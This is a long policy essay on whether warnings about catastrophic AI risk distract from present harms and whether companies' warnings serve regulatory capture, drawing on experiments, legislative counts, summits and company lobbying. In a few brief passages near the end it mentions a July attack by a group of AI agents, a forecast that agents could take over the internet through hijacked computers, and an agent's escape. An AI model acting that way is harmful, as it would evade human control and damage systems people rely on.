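The best evidence on the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

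Participants in each treatment group read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another only about immediate harms, and a third only about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

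Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the average change in these ratings among people who read the existential headlines. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They registered 69, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance.

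| Rating | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 in US) | Study 2 (3,000 in US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800 in US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1–10 | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 1–10 | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

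The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. They changed people's views of present harms only a little, and mostly upwards. In the third study, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and immediate harm more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They thought the two kinds of harm would have about equal impact if they happened.

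The exception is in Study 2, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, as the distraction claim predicts. After correction the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the fall did not recur in Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi call the results on impact mixed and conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. That is a fair reading, but Study 3 differed from Study 2 in having no British participants and in asking each person to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The title of their article is therefore firmer than the results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

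The design limits the finding in other ways. Participants used rating scales, so they could rate every danger highly without having to prioritize one over another. They also read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, whereas the distraction claim is about years of news coverage. The control group had probably already seen much of that coverage.

It is also unclear how much of that coverage was about machines escaping control. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted news stories by type of risk and found little coverage of AI failures and limitations, the category that includes AI pursuing its own goals, and more of misuse, discrimination and misinformation. If most people rarely read about runaway AI, it is unlikely to have distracted them from present harms.

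### Which warnings make people act

Campaigners need people to act as well as worry, and extinction seems to be a poor subject for a campaign. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

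Messages about jobs did best. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least between wordings. Existential risk scored lowest overall. The abstract slightly overstates this result by calling it the weakest theme "across all demographics", since it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method complements Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales by forcing people to choose, and they put jobs and children ahead of extinction. But the test measured how persuasive the messages were, not whether hearing about extinction made people care less about jobs. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could lower its average, as a message about AI as a therapist did for mental health.

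Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, and they want governments to prevent catastrophe. This makes their report that existential-risk messages fail more believable than the same report from a critic of existential-risk policy. However, they also recommend a strategy of campaigning on everyday harms to win support for rules that cover larger ones.

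Search data suggest the same. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly in May 2023, when AI scientists and executives signed a public statement about extinction, but the AI safety summit that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when they rose together with searches about suicides linked to chatbots, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Search figures are volatile, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, and a single surge doesn't show that a movement has formed. But the surge followed a death, and it can be explained without any change in how experts described the risks.

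### Do worries about AI add to each other?

The distraction claim assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Worries about AI may instead add to each other. Someone who learns a new reason to distrust a company's product does not usually worry less about its other faults. Concern about immediate harms rose in Hoes and Gilardi's first study, which is consistent with this view, though the effect was weaker in the third.

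Present harms and catastrophic risks may themselves be connected, as well as people's worries about them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse. If that is right, a government that reduces present harms also lowers the risk of catastrophe, and someone who cares only about human survival has a reason to support that work.

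Some remedies also address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that a scandal over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help against catastrophic risks too. They concede that a legislature might stop at age limits for chatbots.

When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, said he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought talk of catastrophe had not distracted policymakers from present harms either. In his view, people worried about catastrophe and people worried about discrimination had benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they were generally unwilling to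 work together. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government and told agencies to address discrimination by algorithms.

A voter can worry about both catastrophe and present harms, but the two may still need separate laws, staff and money. Testing a model for biological-weapons knowledge will not show that a hiring tool rejects older applicants, nor will an age-bias audit find a model that deceives its developer.

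### Why regulators differ from survey participants

A survey that exposes respondents to a framing only once cannot show how a regulator will behave. Officials hear from lobbyists, scientists and colleagues for years, and they have limited money and time. A regulator who hires a specialist in biological weapons may be unable to afford one in credit scoring, and a legislative committee that spends its spring on frontier models has less time for the tools landlords use to screen tenants. The people officials hire or consult will also tend to notice problems that are already familiar to them.

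*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but do not show what happens to official agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts their experiments with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

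The most direct test would compare agencies' budgets and staff before and after catastrophe became a prominent subject. Counts of official documents are weaker evidence, because writing a document takes far fewer resources than enforcing a rule, but they show which harms officials and legislators thought worth mentioning.

### What American officials write about

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) classified 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. A language model recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether it described specific measures against them. The table shows seven of the risks, and one document can count under several.

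| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
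| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 21 | 3% | 1 |

These figures suggest that fear of runaway machines did not dominate federal policy. AI pursuing its own goals, the risk closest to the loss-of-control framing, appears in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination. Privacy and fraud, both present harms, appear more often than weapons and mass harm.

A supporter of the distraction claim could reply that catastrophe need not involve a machine with its own goals. Dangerous capabilities and mass harm each appear in more documents than discrimination does. The figures are therefore consistent with a narrower claim, that catastrophic misuse gets more attention than discrimination. They do not show that one displaced the other, because the counts combine six years and do not track changes over that time. The archive also mostly excludes general laws, and much American protection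 against discrimination is in civil-rights law that never mentions AI.

Concentrated power, a risk that belongs to the human-choice framing, receives the least attention in the table. Only 21 documents mention it, and only one describes detailed measures against it. Competitive racing is mentioned in 251 documents, but only 41 of them go into detail. If any issue has dropped out of federal policy, it is more likely to be the power of AI companies than fraud or privacy.

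Talk of national security is more likely than talk of extinction to draw attention away from present harms. National security comes up in 415 of the documents, compared with 170 for health care and 93 for finance. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to AI-enabled fraud, yet only a fifth of the documents that discuss such fraud mention the sector. Hung and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove neglect, because banks already operate under many general rules.

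State officials have written even less about catastrophe. For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read reports from 18 state committees on AI, most published in 2023 and 2024. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals, although 48 percent of the research papers used for comparison did. About 13 percent of the reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, while 61 percent mentioned discrimination and toxic content and 44 percent mentioned misinformation.

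The committees gave more attention to the benefits of AI than to harms of any kind. They discussed benefits more often and in more depth than risks in government services and health care, and they listed no risks at all for agriculture. Eleven of the 18 reports gave economic growth as a motive for the committee's work. In these states, the promise of AI took up more of officials' attention than the threat of catastrophe did.

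New laws show a similar pattern. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that American states had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by the start of July. Fourteen concerned companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois was about to add a full law on frontier models, while Connecticut had adopted whistleblower protections, one narrow part of that approach. In such a count, a short disclosure rule counts the same as a demanding audit law, so the total measures legislators' interest better than it measures the burden on companies.

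Broad protection against algorithmic discrimination declined, and Babwah Brennen describes its "near total collapse" in 2026. Colorado greatly reduced the scope of its law, which had been the leading example. The states that abandoned broad discrimination bills mostly turned to bills on chatbots, children and consumer protection, which also address present harms, although a critic might still see distraction because frontier laws were spreading, if slowly, in the same period. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes the change as a move from bills covering many sectors to narrow ones aimed at particular harms.

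Federal pressure better explains part of this change. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that placed more than a minimal burden on companies, though the order exempted some subjects, including child safety. In the order he also criticised Colorado's law by name, saying that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. That objection is to anti-discrimination rules themselves and does not depend on any view about catastrophe.

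Babwah Brennen is cautious about how much the order explains. Child safety would probably have drawn legislators' attention anyway, and the amount of federal broadband money at stake did not clearly predict which states passed AI laws. The suicides had already made chatbots a national concern, and both parties can agree on child safety. Of the 14 chatbot laws, six passed in states where Democrats controlled the government and eight in states where Republicans did.

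### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

International summits are another test of the claim, because catastrophe was central to the early ones and less central to later ones. If talk of catastrophe had been drawing attention away from present harms, those harms should have received more attention as that talk declined.

The first summit, called the AI Safety Summit, took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Its declaration warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. It also mentioned bias and privacy, but the summit's programme was mostly about those models. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that month to test advanced models. The summit also gave Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, an audience for her argument that present harms deserved the same urgency. She asked whether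 losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm was not existential for the person who lost it.

By the Paris summit of February 2025, called the AI Action Summit, the word "safety" had gone from the title. The closing statement emphasised inclusive and sustainable AI, and investment took up much of the event. J. D. Vance, the new US vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. India named its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and built it around people, planet and progress. Work, development and the environment gained space at the summits after Bletchley, as the distraction claim would predict, but so did investment, and the summits produced no binding rules on discrimination or any other subject.

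Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks. The government added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is the clearest case of a government setting a present harm aside while still working on catastrophic misuse. But the institute did not drop all present harms, since the government also gave it a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The new remit fits the misuse framing, which covers harms of every scale but leaves out discrimination because it can happen without anyone intending it.

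In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept its work on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, criticised the use of national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Migineishvili and colleagues describe how his administration treated the earlier policies as barriers to innovation. The order covered both catastrophic risks and discrimination, so revoking it weakened protection against both.

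Trump's election explains these American changes better than a new framing does. His administration wanted fewer rules for AI companies and disliked anti-discrimination policy, and would have done so even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Framing still affected which parts of the earlier policy survived, because officials who wanted to keep testing models had a better chance if they described the work as national security.

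Federal policy shifted again in 2026. By July, Babwah Brennen reports, the administration was restricting or delaying the release of some of the most advanced models on national-security grounds, though it still opposed state laws on frontier AI. This renewed federal attention to catastrophic capabilities cannot have started the retreat from broad discrimination rules, which began the year before, when Colorado postponed its law.

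### Europe postponed one half of its law

Events in the EU are harder to explain for anyone who doubts that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, which protect people such as job applicants and borrowers, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Yet the European Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which cover catastrophic risks, began in August 2026 as planned.

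The Commission gave practical reasons when it proposed the delay in November 2025. The technical standards that set out how companies can comply were late, guidance was missing, and some member states had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission also presented the delay as part of a wider effort to simplify digital law and reduce costs for business.

These reasons are credible because the two parts of the Act are enforced differently. The AI Office alone supervises the small number of developers of general-purpose models, and it had a code of practice to work with by the summer of 2025. The high-risk rules cover many industries in 27 countries, and each country needs its own enforcers. A government unconcerned about catastrophe could have faced the same delays.

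Lobbying mattered too, but it doesn't easily explain why only the rules for high-risk uses were delayed. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies asked the Commission for a two-year pause on both those rules and the rules for general-purpose models. The official reasons explain why starting on time was difficult, but not how hard anyone tried. A supporter of the distraction claim can fairly ask whether officials would have found a way if they had considered unfair hiring as urgent as biological weapons.

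The rest of the Act's timetable is evidence against a general preference for tackling catastrophic risks first. The bans on uses such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, six months before any duty on general-purpose models. Those bans needed no technical standards, which supports the Commission's explanation. The rules for general-purpose models also include duties on copyright and documentation, so they are not aimed only at preventing disasters.

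### California signed both kinds of law

California's record gives less support to the distraction claim. Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic risk, in September 2025. Two weeks later he signed a law on companion chatbots and vetoed a bill that would have required human involvement when employers used AI to discipline or dismiss workers. His stated objection was that the bill was too broad and would impose notices on businesses using ordinary tools, and business groups had campaigned against it. Both facts suggest reasons for the veto other than distraction. He had also vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on catastrophic risk, the year before, so he rejected demanding bills on both catastrophic risk and present harms and signed milder ones on each.

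In 2026, a year after the veto, he signed frontier-AI and worker-protection laws in the same month. Attention to catastrophic risk had not stopped the legislature from addressing present harms, at least in a state with a full-time legislature and a large professional staff. A smaller state might have to choose between the two. Even so, Connecticut restricted AI-driven pricing and protected whistleblowers at frontier developers in a single year, though it left out the risk assessments, incident reports and audits that would have taken the most work to enforce.

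## Do warnings about uncontrollable AI serve the companies that give them?

Even if warnings about catastrophe do not distract people from present harms, they may still benefit the companies that give them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recalls. People who make this charge usually combine several claims:

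- Warnings advertise a product, because anything that could threaten humanity must be very capable.
- Warnings make developers the indispensable experts on the danger.
- Warnings justify rules that large companies can meet and their rivals can't.
- Warnings help companies to offer voluntary promises in place of enforceable duties.

The claims about rules and promises conflict, because keeping a rival out of the market takes a strict rule, not a voluntary promise. A company may want strict rules in one area and weak ones in another, but a single measure can rarely serve both purposes.

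### Warnings as advertising

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was OpenAI's research director at the time. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion article, cites the episode as a reason to doubt his later warnings, since GPT-2 now looks primitive. OpenAI released the full model within nine months and reported no strong evidence of misuse. The warning drew attention to GPT-2 but couldn't have increased its sales, because OpenAI wasn't selling it.

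A clearer commercial effect came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei published the second of two essays about slowing AI development. He mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own to improve security, and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday, which sell business software, fell that day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Investors seem to have reacted to the remark about software, which suggested Claude could replace such companies' products, rather than to his warning about control.

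Warnings about misuse probably advertise a product better than warnings about loss of control. A model that can find flaws in software may impress a bank, but the bank won't want one that ignores instructions. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes safety and transparency as the centre of Anthropic's brand, so the company's warnings may do more to promote it as a careful supplier than to promote Claude as a powerful product.

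Fear can also cost a company customers. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), another opinion article, cites a CNBC report that Anthropic would list a backlash against AI among the risks in its filing for a public share offering. It is unknown whether warnings raise sales overall. Hoes and Gilardi did not ask whether their headlines about extinction made people want to buy AI products.

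### How industries capture their regulators

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defines regulatory capture as the process by which an industry comes to dominate the agencies or legislatures that oversee it. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory, thought that industries generally acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving any new major carriers.

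Rules can protect established companies simply by being expensive to follow. If complying with an AI law costs $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 percent of it on compliance, while one with $50 million spends 40 percent. Townhall contrasts such fixed costs with liability, which grows with what a product does and so burdens large companies too.

Regulatory capture can happen without corruption, because regulators often depend on companies for facts about the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that this dependence, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, makes AI regulation especially prone to capture. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that people overlook risks such as addiction and the loss of skills, and that the power of technology companies affects which risks count as safety problems.

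Research on AI policy supports the fear that companies will weaken regulation more than the fear that they will use it to shut out rivals. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, who worried most that companies would bring about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine companies managing the information that policymakers receive. The interviews record informed opinion and do not measure how lobbying changed any law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades and have more often used existing rules to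 their advantage.

Safety work can weaken regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies' evaluations and alignment methods can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) predicts that overly vague laws will lead to deference to standards that companies propose. California's SB 53 partly relies on company standards, since large developers write their own frameworks under it.

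A warning that nobody fully understands AI could strengthen this dependence. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, told The Indian Express that if only the organisations building a technology can understand it, only they can credibly define its risks. She thinks this gives companies influence over what counts as evidence and when safeguards are good enough. The obvious remedy is independent testing, which a company that wanted to remain the only expert would probably resist.

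### What the companies supported

Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements, especially when a measure burdens the companies that back it. The table lists the main measures. In the second column, "Anthropic" and "OpenAI" mean the companies, not every employee.

| Measure | Backers | Main cost to them | Would it bind them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024), as amended | Anthropic, with reservations | Yearly outside audits, a way to shut models down, greater exposure to lawsuits | Yes |
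| SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | Publishing a safety framework and following it; fines for breaking it | Yes |
| SB 813, in its 2025 form | OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2026 | Fees and access for a private certifier, offset by protection in some lawsuits | Only if they chose to join |
| AB 1405, in its 2025 form | OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2026 | Little, because it regulates auditors | Not directly |
| Anthropic's own slowdown (2026) | Anthropic | At least six weeks' delay to its next model, reassigned staff, outside evaluators | No |
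| Amodei's proposed federal law (2026) | Anthropic | Waits of 60 to 90 days; officials could block its models | Yes |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (2026) | Over 1,200 employees; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Nothing immediate | No |
| White House accord (2026) | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Auditors' fees and a new board committee | No |

OpenAI's early record suggests that it wanted to avoid duties more than it wanted to burden rivals. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. A year later California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have set binding rules for models costing more than $100 million to train. Small developers had little direct reason to fear the bill, so a company seeking protection from start-ups might have welcomed it. OpenAI opposed it, as did Google and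 Meta. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set such rules.

More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported SB 1047, many of them against their employers' position. Anthropic's role was more ambiguous. It asked for changes, including an end to the state's power to penalise poor precautions before a catastrophe. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the law should punish bad outcomes rather than prescribe methods. Legislators accepted several of the changes, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. Its argument was defensible, but the changes also made the bill less burdensome for Anthropic.

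The companies split again over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which would have required little extra work from the company because it already published much of what the bill required. OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have avoided duplicate paperwork, but it could also have let a negotiated agreement replace a state duty. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

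By 2026 OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, and both companies supported two bills on outside checks on AI developers. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. That defence could save a company more in court than it spent on certification, so unless the defence is removed, support for the bill is weak evidence that a company is making a sacrifice.

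The idea behind SB 813 has roots in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote. The paper proposed that governments make companies buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. This could bring in expertise that governments lack, but a regulator whose income depends on the companies it checks has a reason to be lenient, so the quality of oversight depends heavily on how readily the government would withdraw a regulator's licence.

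### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of agents might do. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, then agree with other companies in democracies on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and finally seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI soon did the same.

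Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a company gains an advantage from limits it accepts for itself only when the state extends them to its competitors. The article uses the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to American laws against Sunday alcohol sales that religious campaigners supported on principle and illegal sellers supported for profit. It argues that Amodei fills both roles.

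However, a company that sincerely believed its warnings would also ask for a law. If caution is expensive, a careful developer that acts alone will lose business to careless ones, so it needs a law that binds them too. Asking for a law therefore doesn't show whether a company is sincere or strategic. What the company gives up before any such law exists is better evidence.

Anthropic has given up some speed in developing and releasing models. Mynavi News reports that it moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. After finishing a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making the next generation more capable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused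 general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, while Google had released four since mid-October.

If, as Amodei claims, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, six weeks matter. Still, some of the work would pay for itself. Better protection for a model's weights also protects a trade secret, and customers prefer a model that follows instructions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

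If all the leading companies agreed to slow down, each would lose much less than by slowing down alone, because none would fall behind the others and all could postpone expensive training. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such agreements could count as competitors restricting output, which antitrust law forbids. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies feared a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Suspicion of self-interest is strongest here because the companies would be deciding together how hard to compete.

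The claim that his rules would crush start-ups is weaker. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the law Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The burden could still be uneven among those developers. Townhall identifies Meta as the most exposed competitor because anyone can download the weights of its open models. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall downloaded copies, so a government power to pull models would be especially hard on Meta.

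Outside evaluators should reduce the need for developers' expertise, provided that they are independent and have enough access. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, claims to take no money from AI companies but gets some from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The article also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract of that size gives Accenture a strong reason to keep its client happy. Mowshowitz adds that evaluators have not received the full access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

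Townhall had objected that Amodei's first essay said nothing about product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits. Amodei responded in his second essay, in November, writing that companies should pay for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, that obeying an AI law should not excuse them, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. These positions are hard to reconcile with a plan to replace enforceable duties with promises.

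It also differs from what some critics expected of him. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, feared that Amodei's support for regulation would lead to a weak federal law that prevented states from passing stronger ones. They had a precedent in Washington state, where technology companies faced calls to ban police use of facial recognition. With Microsoft's support, the state passed a law with optional audits instead.

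### The employees' letter and the White House accord

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools it would need to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, Fortune reported. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", committed nobody to slowing down. The text, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also states that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which a sceptic could call an advertisement.

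But the letter doesn't look like a coordinated corporate campaign. Meta's chief scientist signed it on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rivals' talk was full of doom, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Days earlier, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft had backed another letter, which presented open models as the path to safety. Employees may also own shares in their companies, so a real slowdown could cost them money.

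The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, is the best example of a promise used in place of a legal duty. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and largely decide what the audit covers.

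Fear of uncontrollable AI can't fully explain the accord's weakness. Trump wanted rapid development. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. The text does allow that lawmakers may later turn the steps into law. Two months after signing, Amodei was asking Congress for binding rules, and wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The accord may still have relieved pressure on the other signatories, though it is hard to know whether Congress would have acted without it.

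### Can a self-serving warning be true?

Someone who profits from a warning may still be right. A company that sells smoke alarms has an interest in making people afraid of fire, but fire is a real danger. Such an interest is a reason to check the evidence, and some of the evidence about AI is much easier to check than the rest.

OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR all published accounts of the July attack, so readers don't have to rely on a single developer. Amodei's forecast, by contrast, depends on his own judgment. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio objects that he did not explain how he reached this estimate. The forecast deserves more suspicion because he runs a company that might benefit from it.

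Many people who give similar warnings have no company to promote. Turing, Good and Wiener gave theirs decades before chatbots were sold. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Townhall traces funding links between Anthropic's investors and the groups that publicised his resignation. Those links may help explain why his message spread so far, but they don't affect whether it was true.

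The critics have interests as well. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in young AI companies may lose money if Congress adopts strict rules. Chinese developers compete with Anthropic, and China's state-run *Global Times* accused Amodei of using "regulatory monopolies" to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If a financial or national interest were enough to dismiss a claim, these objections could be dismissed too.

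### Who gains from the other framings

The misuse framing benefits developers most directly, because it puts the blame on their customers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if the developers accept oversight through private certification. This would write part of the misuse framing into law.

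Misuse warnings also favour companies that keep their models on their own servers, where they can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. In a statement on open models described by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. A crackdown could keep dangerous abilities from spreading and would also protect Anthropic's most valuable product from imitation. Anthropic denied ever advocating a ban on open models.

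Treating AI harm as ordinary product failure suits companies that oppose new laws and don't want to slow down. If an agent's escape is a bug, the developer can fix it and carry on. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argued that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions, and that such interventions could make things much worse. A company lobbying against pauses could quote them. But people injured by an ordinary product can sue its manufacturer, and the company would have to leave out Narayanan and Kapoor's later argument, reported by The Indian Express, that companies should be responsible for harm their agents cause even if nobody intended it, including during internal tests.

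Even the human-choice framing can be convenient for companies. The White House accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and the industry's harshest critics could agree with that. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the statement approvingly and presents it as part of an effort to avoid heavy regulation. In the accord, responsibility means that companies supervise themselves and face no penalty if they do it badly.

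Molnar thinks companies gain most by switching between framings. She told The Indian Express that they attribute spectacular harm to an autonomous system that surprised everyone, and mundane harm to an operator who misused a tool. Her claim would be fairly easy to test by comparing what one company says about its systems in public warnings, sales material and court.

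## Does describing AI as an agent shift blame away from people?

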